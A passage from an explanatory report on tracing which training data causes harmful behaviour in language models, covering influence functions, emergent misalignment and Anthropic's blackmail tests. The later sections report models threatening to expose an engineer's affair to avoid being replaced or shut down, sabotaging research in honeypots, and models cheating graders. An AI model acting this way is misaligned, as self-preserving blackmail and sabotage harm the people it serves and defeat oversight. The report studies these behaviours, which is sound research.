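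On safety-related documents, the gap after DPO was 7.5 points smaller without the safety data. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety supervision is "a primary driver" of unfaithfulness in this area. That claim is stronger than the results support, because more than 80 percent of the gap remained without the safety data, and DPO on the filtered data still widened the overall gap by 11.5 points, compared with 12.1 on the full data. The gap is a difference between two rates, so treating it as a harm rate requires an assumption. The published models summarise almost perfectly the safety-related documents they agree with. If the retrained models do too, the gap is close to the rate at which they misreport the rest. PN for the safety data would then be at least about 0.19, well below one half. It could be higher, but these rates do not establish that.

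The differences are also small in terms of documents, with the 7.5 points amounting to about 29 of the 386 and the 2.2 points after fine-tuning to about 8. There are no repeat runs, and no control with an equal number of random examples removed. A control would have been useful because the average score on general ability tests also fell, from 64.3 to 59.1 after DPO, so the filtering removed more than safety training.

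For facts and mathematics, the gap after DPO was 4.2 points larger without the safety data. Unless this was chance, the same examples cause misreporting of some documents and prevent it for others, so monotonicity fails. These opposing effects also explain why the figure for all documents changed by only 1.6 points. An investigator who looked only at that figure might have concluded that safety data hardly affects faithfulness.

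Removing the safety data is not a remedy, because it lowered scores on the safety tests by more than 30 points. Zahraei and colleagues also tried changing what DPO rewards. They took the published Tulu 3 checkpoint from before DPO and ran DPO on 1,119 new pairs, in which the accepted response faithfully summarised a document containing a claim the model should reject. The resulting gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the published DPO model under the same conditions. The starting checkpoint had a gap of only 6.3 points on that test, so the new pairs did not reduce it. Most of the improvement over the published model probably came from leaving out the original preference data. Zahraei and colleagues did not check how the new training affected safety or general ability.

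## Emergent misalignment: dividing the blame among many training examples

The suspect preference pairs in OLMo 2 were a small minority in a mostly harmless dataset. In emergent misalignment experiments, by contrast, researchers fine-tune a model on data in which half or all of the examples are bad in one narrow way, and the model then misbehaves on subjects the data doesn't cover. The dataset as a whole plainly causes the harm, but it is much harder to say how much each of its thousands of examples contributes, because leaving out any one of them would change the model's behaviour very little.

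### The finding and its controls

Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have since found the same effect with bad medical advice and with training in which a model learned to cheat its grader.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment with bad career advice. They started from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B and trained it on 5,900 conversations in which an assistant misleads people about their careers. They asked the model 44 general questions before and after this training, from how to put out a pan of burning oil to what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rated more than 95 percent of the answers as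 aligned before the training and about 45 percent as misaligned after it. If the unit is one response and the contrast is no further training, the whole dataset's probability of necessity (PN) is at least 0.89 and its probability of sufficiency (PS) is between 0.42 and 0.47.

That contrast leaves open whether it mattered that the advice was bad, since any further training might weaken a model's safety training. One control therefore keeps the subject of the dataset but replaces the bad answers with good ones. Paulo and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that models trained on such benign versions do not become misaligned to a comparable degree. This supports the claim that the harmful content was necessary, meaning that the same kind of training would not have caused the misalignment without it.

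In another control, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but told the model that it was for educational purposes. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code causes the harm only when nothing in the conversation excuses it. One explanation is that unexcused bad behaviour strengthens a harmful persona the model had already learned. Researchers can test this by manipulating the model's activations.

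The career advice shows that flawed code isn't necessary for broad misalignment in general, and neither control shows that it is. Both controls also treat the dataset as a single block.

### What an influence function estimates

The direct way to measure one example's effect is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for 5,900 examples requires 5,900 training runs, or more if each needs repeats. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled them up to large language models in 2023.

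Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts example z. Suppose the developer gives one example a little extra weight ε and minimises again. Setting ε to −1/n would cancel the example's own weight, which amounts to deleting it. The influence function gives the rate at which some behaviour φ, such as a score for misaligned answers, changes as ε moves away from zero:

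dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the example's loss. It points in the direction in which the model would get worse at the example fastest, and the minus sign reverses it.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse H⁻¹ reduces movement in steep directions, where a small step would cost the model a lot on the rest of the data, and allows more movement in flat ones.
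- ∇φ(θ̂) describes how the behaviour responds to a small change in each parameter.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives the balance condition behind the formula. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight shifts the gradient away from zero, and the parameters move until H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0. Solving for dθ̂/dε and multiplying by ∇φ gives the influence. If the influence is positive, more weight on the example increases the behaviour. Deleting the example should change φ by about −1/n times the influence.

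The estimate can be accurate for deleting one training example but wrong for deleting many, as a model with one parameter shows. Suppose training sets the parameter to the average of 100 numbers, and that average is 10. If one of the numbers is 60, the formula predicts that deleting it will lower the average by 0.5, and the true figure is 0.505. If instead fifty of the numbers are 15 and fifty are 5, adding up the individual influences of the 15s predicts that deleting them all will lower the average by 2.5, but it actually falls by 5. The estimate for half the dataset is off by a factor of two even though this model meets every assumption behind the formula.

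The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss is strictly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. But a large network's loss has many low points, and Paulo and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute or invert it for a large model. Researchers instead use an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds it from much smaller matrices for each layer. Because of these departures from the theory, an influence score is a hypothesis about what retraining would show, and investigators have to check it by retraining, as Xiao and Aranguri did for OLMo 2.

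### Unequal examples

Paulo and colleagues ran this check on three datasets of bad advice, about cars, careers and education. To define φ, they sampled ten answers to each test question from the misaligned model and weighted each answer by how far its score lay from the average for that question. The estimate then reflects what separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, rather than features they share, such as being in English. They compared EK-FAC with a score that takes less compute, the cosine similarity between an example's gradient and the behaviour's gradient, and the two gave similar results.

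They trained twelve models on each altered dataset, one for each combination of four sets of starting parameters and three orderings of the data. Chance variation between runs is therefore much less of a worry than in the OLMo 2 experiments. The table gives approximate results for OLMo 3 7B and career advice. WildGuard is an existing classifier that detects harmful text. They used it to rank examples by how confidently it labels them harmful.

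| Examples removed | Misaligned responses (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| A random 20 percent | 45 |
| The 20 percent with most influence | 40 |
| The 20 percent with least influence | 55 |
| The 20 percent most harmful according to WildGuard | 45 |
| The 20 percent least harmful according to WildGuard | 47 |

All of these conversations contain bad advice, but the effect of leaving some out of training depends heavily on which ones are left out. One of the most influential tells a person returning to work after three years away to claim that they had been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years' experience, which is unhelpful but not sinister.

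Removing the least influential fifth of the examples raised the rate of misaligned responses by almost ten points, so those examples must have been preventing some of them. Yet a model trained only on those examples still becomes misaligned. They do harm when added to a clean model, but in a dataset of worse advice they reduce misalignment by diluting that advice. Monotonicity can therefore fail even when every example is bad.

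PN for the most influential fifth of the dataset (1,180 conversations) is at least 5/45, or 0.11, which is a weak guarantee for the worst part of the data. In the sufficiency experiments, however, training on one selection of only 5 percent of the examples (295 conversations) produced up to 60 percent misaligned responses, while another selection of the same size produced 20 percent. Even a random 5 percent produced a slightly higher rate than the full dataset.

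Paulo and colleagues tested whether the scores were informative between the extremes by sorting the data by influence, cutting it into tenths and training models separately on each tenth. The misalignment rate rose fairly steadily with influence. Compared with a random tenth, it was about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth and about 20 points higher for the top tenth. Some of this difference may reflect how well the models learned the bad advice itself. Training on the least influential fifth lowered the share of bad answers to questions within the training subject from about 95 percent to just under 80.

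WildGuard did poorly in the table partly because it had classed every conversation as harmful, so they could be ranked only by small differences in its confidence. It did better when used to choose training examples, and its tenths also showed a gradient, though usually a shallower one. In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, it changed the misalignment rate about as much as EK-FAC did. It also told the two halves apart almost perfectly, with an AUC (the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one) of 0.9998, against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC was still slightly better for filtering, apparently because the bad examples it found had more effect. A developer who just wants to clean a mixed dataset may therefore need only a good classifier.

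It remains unclear why some bad advice contributes more to misalignment. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as subtlety, potential harm and confidence. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence.

### Rankings that do not transfer

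An outsider who cannot compute gradients on a commercial model could try computing them on an open one instead. Paulo and colleagues tested this approach with ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. The same data was enough to make all of them misaligned, but the ranking of its examples carried over much less well from one model to another.

On the car advice, the influence scores of most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Repeat runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance in training accounts for only part of the disagreement between models.

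Retraining OLMo confirmed that influence scores from other models are generally less useful than its own. When its training data was filtered with other models' scores, the difference between removing the most and the least influential examples was generally smaller. Models of the same family were not reliably better substitutes. Scores from other models were still usually better than chance, so they can help a developer decide what to remove, but they are weak evidence that a particular conversation was an important cause of harm in another model.

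### Influence on a concept

An influence function needs a definition of the behaviour, and a single harmful answer often defines it poorly. Kowal and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying and using a weapon, but also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Standard influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, which have little to do with violence.

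Their alternative, Concept Influence, changes only φ in the formula, replacing it with the model's activation along a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". For the revenge answer, it picked out training examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues also derived two faster scores by simplifying the formula. Replacing H and the terms linking parameters to activations with the identity matrix leaves roughly v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where v is the trait's direction, a is the activation, x is the prompt, y is the training answer and y′ is the answer the model would have given anyway. This score, Projection Difference, measures how far the training answer lies from the model's own in the direction of the trait. Vector Filter drops the model's own answer and keeps only v · a(x, y). Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, excluding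 the time needed to invert the Hessian, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter.

The retraining tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and four datasets of political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless, so a method could do well just by separating good examples from bad. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, a method had to find differences among examples that were all bad. The two papers share some authors, so they are not fully independent.

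Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence beat standard influence functions across these datasets. Training on only the methods' highest-ranked 10 to 20 percent of examples could make a model considerably more "evil" than training on everything. With the insecure code, Qwen scored about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about ten times higher after training on the selected examples. The scoring methods that need little compute did well when the training subject was close to the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics, where the bad examples contain wrong sums and nothing that looks evil.

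The scores that take little compute performed better on a more realistic dataset. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 percent are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised the model's score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on just the 5 percent of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest produced the same ability score, with an evil score of 0.8.

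Vector Filter and Projection Difference compare activations in a model before it has been fine-tuned, so they are useful for screening data in advance. But they do not estimate what would happen if an example were missing. As with the activation vectors in OLMo 2, only retraining shows whether the selected examples cause the harm.

### Many causes, none of them necessary

Evidence about a group of training examples is hard to apply to its individual members. Suppose a dataset contains 6,000 harmful examples, and a model misbehaves whenever at least 1,500 of them are present. Removing any single example leaves 5,999, and the model still misbehaves, so each example has a PN of 0. Each example's influence is also 0, because slightly changing its weight makes no difference this far above the threshold. Yet removing all 6,000 would eliminate the harm.

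This is overdetermination, as with the two marksmen, except that either marksman's shot was sufficient on its own. Adding one harmful example to a clean dataset would do nothing, so each example also has a PS of 0. An investigator who tested the examples one at a time, by either method, would conclude that none of them was to blame.

The career advice data roughly resembles this case. Removing a random fifth of the data did not change the misalignment rate, and training on a random 5 percent was enough to produce it. A single pass over 1 percent, or 59 conversations, was not enough. But when Paulo and colleagues repeated the data to keep the amount of training constant, the most influential 1 percent recovered most of the effect.

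Theories of actual causation, which aim to identify the events that caused a particular outcome, address cases like these. Under these theories, an event can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it. In one approach, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Any 1,500 harmful examples are enough to produce the behaviour, but 1,499 are not, so each of the 6,000 examples is a cause by this test.

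Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of an actual cause that tests whether changing a fact would change the outcome while some other facts are held fixed. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrate it with a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all women. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her as a woman, so neither fact passes the "but for" test. But Alice never failed a credit check, and if that fact is held fixed while her gender is changed, she gets the loan. Her gender is therefore an actual cause of the rejection. Her credit is not, because changing it would not get her the loan whichever facts were held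 fixed.

In the modern version of the definition, a set of variables is an actual cause if changing them while holding some other variables at their actual values would change the outcome, and changing only part of the set would not. In the invented case, stopping the behaviour requires removing 4,501 examples, because removing 4,500 leaves 1,500, which is still enough to produce it. Every set of 4,501 examples is therefore an actual cause, and each example belongs to many such sets.

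Hana Chockler and Halpern quantified this in 2004 as a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate. Here k is 4,500, so each example has a degree of responsibility of 1/4,501. If all 6,000 examples had been needed, k would be 0 and each example's degree of responsibility would be 1. The measure is awkward for assigning blame because adding more harmful examples lowers the responsibility of each one. If the developer had used 60,000 harmful examples instead of 6,000, each one's responsibility would have fallen to 1/58,501, although the dataset would have been worse.

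These numbers are easy to work out because the invented case is symmetric. Real examples have unequal effects, and *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing harm in systems of several AI agents, points out that deciding what counts as an actual cause is then NP-hard in general. No known method for solving an NP-hard problem stays fast as the problem grows. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds every actual cause of an event, and shows that it is practical for up to 15 variables. Fine-tuning datasets have thousands of examples, and testing each combination would need another training run.

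### Why separate PNs can add up to more than one

The PNs of individual causes add up to too little when the harm is overdetermined, and to too much when the causes need each other. If a fire needs both a match and petrol, each has a PN of 1, and the total is 2. Each PN measures how much of the harm would disappear without that cause, so the total double-counts any harm that needed both causes.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, use the lung cancer risks from smoking and asbestos to illustrate the problem. The risk was 0.12 percent with neither exposure, 0.95 percent with smoking alone, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone and 4.51 percent with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, the probability of necessity (PN) for a smoker who worked with asbestos and developed cancer is (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51 = 0.85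 for smoking and (4.51 − 0.95)/4.51 = 0.79 for asbestos, a total of 1.64.

To obtain shares, Luo and colleagues first divide such patients into types according to what would have happened under each combination of exposures. If only one exposure made the difference, it gets all the responsibility. If the cancer needed both, or if either would have been enough, each gets half. If the cancer would have occurred anyway, neither gets any. Nobody can tell which type a patient belongs to, so the shares are averaged over the types. Smoking's share comes to

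(4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 51.8 percent

Asbestos gets 45.6 percent, and the patient's background risk gets the remaining 2.7 percent. The four risks do not determine how common each type is, but this unknown cancels out when both kinds of joint case are split equally.

These shares assume that nothing confounds the exposures with the disease, that neither exposure ever prevents it, and that an equal split is fair. The last assumption is a value judgement. Under a rule that treats an employer's negligence as worse than smoking, asbestos's share is between 56 and 57 percent. Courts may also decline to divide responsibility. In a British case from 2011, an employee's exposure to asbestos at work had raised the risk of disease by only about 18 percent, which would give a PN of about 0.15 under monotonicity. The Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to that exposure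 because it had materially increased the risk.

The equal-split rule also applies to the two groups of source models in OLMo 2's preference data, whose PNs likewise added up to more than one. Xiao and Aranguri did not publish a harm rate with both groups removed. Under monotonicity, that rate must lie between 0 and the 2.33 percent measured without the first group. The first group's share is therefore between 39 and 55 percent, and the second's is between 30 and 45 percent, with the first always about 9 points larger. Retraining one more model without either group would have given single figures instead of ranges, apart from chance variation between runs.

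### Shares for thousands of examples

Luo and colleagues cover only two causes and leave three or more for future work. But their equal-split formula gives the same result as the Shapley value, a much older method from game theory that works for any number of causes. A cause's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when that cause is added, taken over all the orders in which the causes could be added one at a time. In the invented case, the behaviour appears when the 1,500th example is added. Each of the 6,000 examples is equally likely to be the 1,500th, so each has a Shapley value of 1/6,000.

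Shapley values always add up to the total effect of having all the causes rather than none. But they rely on the assumption that every order of adding the causes deserves equal weight, including orders that pass through datasets no developer would use. They also depend on what counts as a single cause. Suppose one supplier provided 5,000 of the harmful examples and another provided 1,000. If each example counts as a cause, the suppliers' shares are 5/6 and 1/6. If each supplier counts as a cause, the first gets all the blame, because its examples are enough to cause the misalignment alone and the second supplier's are not.

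Urbaniak and colleagues propose the probabilistic causal impact (PCI) score, which combines PN and PS with holding facts fixed. To score a candidate cause, a computer repeatedly draws a random set of causes that includes it and a random set of other facts to hold fixed. It then simulates the outcome twice, once with the causes at their actual values and once with them changed. In the simplest version, the candidate scores a point when the actual outcome occurs in the first simulation but not in the second.

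They test it on a version of the bank that checks the credit of 20 percent of women and occasionally makes exceptions. For Alice, PNS is 0.045 for gender and 0.18 for credit, so it assigns more blame to her credit record, which the bank probably never looked at. PCI is 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit. Gender scores higher on PCI because half of the simulations hold fixed whether she failed a check.

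PCI scores are meant for comparing causes and need not add up to one. They depend on how the random sets are drawn. In the invented case, if every set size from 1 to 6,000 is equally likely, each example scores about 0.22. If every possible subset is equally likely, the score is practically 0, because nearly all subsets contain about 3,000 examples, and removing 3,000 does not stop the behaviour.

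| Measure in the invented case | Each example | All 6,000 added up |
|---|---|---|
| PN | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/4,501 | 1.33 |
| Shapley value | 1/6,000 | 1 |
| PCI, all set sizes equally likely | 0.22 | about 1,313 |

In one test with an hour of computing time, PCI identified causes with 85 percent accuracy among as many as 89 variables, whereas an exact search for actual causes ran out of time at 17 variables. But PCI needs a causal model that can simulate the outcome with little computing time, and for training data, investigators can fully trust only another training run as a simulation. Exact Shapley values require eight versions of the model for three data sources and 1,024 for ten. Responsibility is therefore much easier to divide among a few suppliers or datasets than among individual examples.

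## Claude's blackmail: pretraining text or missing safety training

In the cases so far, the suspected cause was something the developer had put into the training data. But in May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed Claude's blackmail largely to missing safety training. Outsiders cannot retrain Claude to check this, because Anthropic releases neither the parameters nor the data. They have to rely on experiments Anthropic chose to publish and on other researchers' experiments with open models.

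### The blackmail tests

Anthropic first reported the blackmail when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the engineer.

A larger Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested sixteen models from several developers. As The Decoder describes it, each model worked as an email agent in a simulated company, with access to sensitive data and no human oversight of its messages. In the best-known scenario, an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut the model down, and the company's emails reveal that he is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about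 evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

Anthropic did not tell the models to blackmail anyone, but it designed the scenario to make blackmail tempting, giving each model a goal, a threat to that goal and a way to remove the threat. The 96 percent blackmail rate was measured in this one contrived scenario, and Anthropic said it had not seen the behaviour in real use.

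A mistake peculiar to Anthropic could not explain why other companies' models, including one from Google, also blackmailed at high rates, so the developers probably had something relevant in common. That could be text from the web or a similar weakness in their safety training.

### Three explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical post from Anthropic, set out three hypotheses about why the Claude 4 models did this:

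1. The safety training was faulty and accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Other training generalised badly. For example, rewards for completing difficult tasks might have taught the model to pursue any goal ruthlessly.
3. The safety training left a gap. It did not cover situations like this one, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI would behave.

They conclude that the third explanation is "largely responsible". It combines two claims, that pretraining supplied the tendency and that later training failed to suppress it. The published evidence for the second claim is considerably stronger.

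At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training was ordinary chat. The model almost never used tools in it, such as an email account, to act on its own. Anthropic had found this sufficient for models that mostly chatted with users, but Claude 4 was also meant to work as an agent.

Anthropic tested whether post-training (the stages after pretraining) had caused the behaviour by putting a smaller Claude model through a reduced version of it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a post for general readers, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. The rate should have risen if post-training had been rewarding blackmail, so this is reasonable evidence against that explanation.

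The reduced run is weaker evidence against the second explanation, because it concentrated on safety data. Kutasov and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small model and found that the models' behaviour kept improving, but they used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. Neither experiment included the full range of coding and problem-solving tasks that would be responsible under the second explanation.

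A small flaw in those tasks could have been enough. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for choosing ships' crews. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When they tested the model on cases where the two differed, it followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice reduced that rate to 13 percent. The two models endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so a chat test would have missed the difference. Most of these results rest on a single run per condition, but the drop is very large.

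One finding points more directly to pretraining. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and that a different name detaches it from the character that safety training shaped. This is plausible, though the rate of misbehaviour was still quite high under the name Claude. The result also doesn't show what kind of text was involved, since a model could learn how such a story continues from thrillers about human blackmailers.

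For the second finding, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the transcripts, even though the stories were not based on blackmail or the other test scenarios. Text like that found in pretraining can therefore change this behaviour, and the change persists through some later training.

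### Training that removed the behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training. They measured the results on three honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave. These covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Without extra training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios very similar to the tests, in which the assistant never misbehaved, but this lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The behaviour was equally good in both sets of transcripts, but the new ones contained more explicit ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to 3 percent.

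Another dataset was much less like the tests. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid and wants to let automated defences do more without human approval. Another copy of Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave.

This advice dataset had only 3 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues report "the same improvement" as with the test-like scenarios, which the shorter post suggests means 3 percent. However, their comparisons of dataset sizes and of the rewriting step both imply about 1 percent, and their introduction gives zero. The table uses 1 percent.

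The last column gives the lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN) for one harmful response, with the absence of each dataset as the component. For example, (22 − 15)/22 = 0.32.

| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Misaligned responses (%) | PN of its absence, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only (30 million tokens) | 15 | 0.32 |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning (29 million tokens) | 3 | 0.86 |
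| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning (85 million tokens) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Advice on dilemmas, without the final rewriting | 19 | 0.14 |
| Advice on dilemmas, rewritten (3 million tokens) | about 1 | 0.95 |

The weaker versions are useful controls. If any further training on ethical scenarios had been enough, the unrewritten advice would have worked too. Kutasov and colleagues also repeated some measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so differences in dataset size do not explain the pattern.

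Other experiments trained models on documents instead of conversations, including invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, as well as stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of these documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, so PN for their absence is at least 0.71. The starting rate is higher than 22 percent because these models had received little safety training and the figure covers blackmail alone. When Kutasov and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, the models that had started out better behaved remained better behaved than the others.

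Success on the honeypots did not always carry over to other situations. Training on test-like scenarios did not improve results on a separate automated assessment of Claude's behaviour, but training on the much smaller advice dataset did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios before release, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

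This also complicates Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues point out that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so neither could have learned about the test from the study. Later models may have, and a model could pass a famous test just by recognising it.

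### How an omission can be a cause

Missing data counts as a cause under a counterfactual definition, even though it cannot act on the model, because training would have produced different parameters if the data had been included.

The difficulty is that too many omissions pass the "but for" test. If a gardener stops watering the plants and they die, they would have survived if the gardener, a neighbour or a passing stranger had watered them. Yet most people blame only the gardener, whose job it was. Blaming an omission therefore requires a standard for what someone should have done, or what normally happens, as well as a counterfactual.

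Training data has the same problem in an extreme form, because countless datasets that nobody has written would have prevented the blackmail if Claude had been trained on them. Influence functions can estimate the effect of adding a new example, but someone has to think of the example first.

For Claude 4, the obvious standard is that a developer who trains a model to use tools should also train it to use them safely, so the relevant omission is safety data involving tools. Anthropic tested this fairly directly by adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to its existing safety exercises, although the task never required the tools. Kutasov and colleagues found that the model improved faster on the honeypots, by an amount they call "small but significant", though their introduction calls the reduction substantial. Because the instructions also changed, the experiment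 does not isolate the effect of the tools.

The advice dataset had a much larger effect and consists entirely of chat, so the absence of tool use was probably not the whole gap. Sonnet 4 may have lacked examples of careful ethical reasoning in any setting, which chat data could have supplied. The experiments support this explanation more strongly than the absence of tool use, which is the omission Anthropic is easiest to fault for.

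These experiments also added the data after Anthropic had finished training Sonnet 4. The same data might have had a smaller effect in the original training, because later stages could have weakened it. The PN values in the table therefore apply to a model trained on the extra data last, and applying them to a differently trained Claude 4 is an assumption.

### Remedies and causes

Insulin treats type 1 diabetes because the disease is a lack of insulin. Aspirin can relieve a headache, but headaches are not caused by a lack of aspirin. Both drugs work, so a treatment's success is not enough to identify the cause of a symptom.

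The advice data raises the same problem. Even if the second explanation were true, and rewards for difficult tasks had made Claude ruthless, good advice data might still have produced the same fall in blackmail, from 22 percent to about 1 percent. The experiment therefore supports the claim that better safety training would have prevented the behaviour, but it hardly helps to decide where the tendency came from.

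The stories about well-behaved AIs are somewhat better evidence about pretraining, because they show that a model's expectations about AI characters affect its behaviour. But they too could have counteracted a tendency that came from elsewhere. To show that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail, Anthropic would have had to pretrain a model without those stories, give it the same later training and find that it blackmailed less. It has not reported such an experiment. Comparing Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate before and after post-training would also have helped identify which stage of training was responsible, though not which text.

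Most press coverage reported the origin of the behaviour as settled. The Next Web's headline mentioned evil AI stories, and Ars Technica's was *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic had encouraged this reading by writing on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Kutasov and colleagues write more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction.

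Even the statement on X was about internet text, which includes news, forum arguments and research on AI risk as well as fiction. According to Futurism, Anthropic added that its post-training "wasn't making it worse — but it also wasn't making it better". Anthropic was responsible for this lack of effective safety training. Readers who saw only the headlines would have blamed novelists, although Anthropic's own experiments show that it could have prevented the blackmail.

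The Next Web also describes the new training stories as showing AIs in situations like Claude's and choosing differently, but Kutasov and colleagues report that their stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots, and that many were about ordinary difficult conversations. If the stories had closely resembled the test, their effect would have been much weaker evidence that general expectations about AI affect behaviour.

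### Changing what a model reads about AI

Other researchers had already run a version of the missing pretraining experiment on much smaller models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, first published in January 2026, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They changed only the text about AI, which gave them four versions:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
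- The filtered model read the same text without most discussion of AI. A blocklist flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining data, which Tice and colleagues replaced with repeats of the remaining text.
- The third model read the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that misbehave, which made up about 1 percent of the total.
- The fourth read the ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations.

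Each test question described a situation and offered a safe action and a misaligned one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The invented documents covered the scenarios in the questions drawn from articles, but not the scenarios in the questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

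| Pretraining text | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents on misbehaving AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents on well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Filtering directly tests whether existing text about AI contributes to misalignment, and the result supports Anthropic's account. For a single misaligned answer from the unfiltered model, PN for that text is at least 0.31 on the article questions and at least 0.45 on the textbook questions. But the blocklist covered general discussion of AI as well as villains such as HAL 9000, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fiction from that of research papers or news. The unfiltered model's 45 percent rate of misaligned answers may also reflect confusion more than an inclination to misbehave, since a model that guessed would choose the misaligned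 action half the time.

Adding documents about misbehaving AIs had little effect. The rate rose by 6 points on the article questions and did not change on the textbook ones. The unfiltered text already contained plenty of such material, so more of it may have been redundant.

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect. On the article questions, it lowered the rate by 36 points, while removing the existing discussion of AI lowered it by 14. An investigator who saw only the 36-point drop and took it as the damage done by existing text would have overestimated that damage about two and a half times. Readers of Anthropic's result with its stories could make the same mistake.

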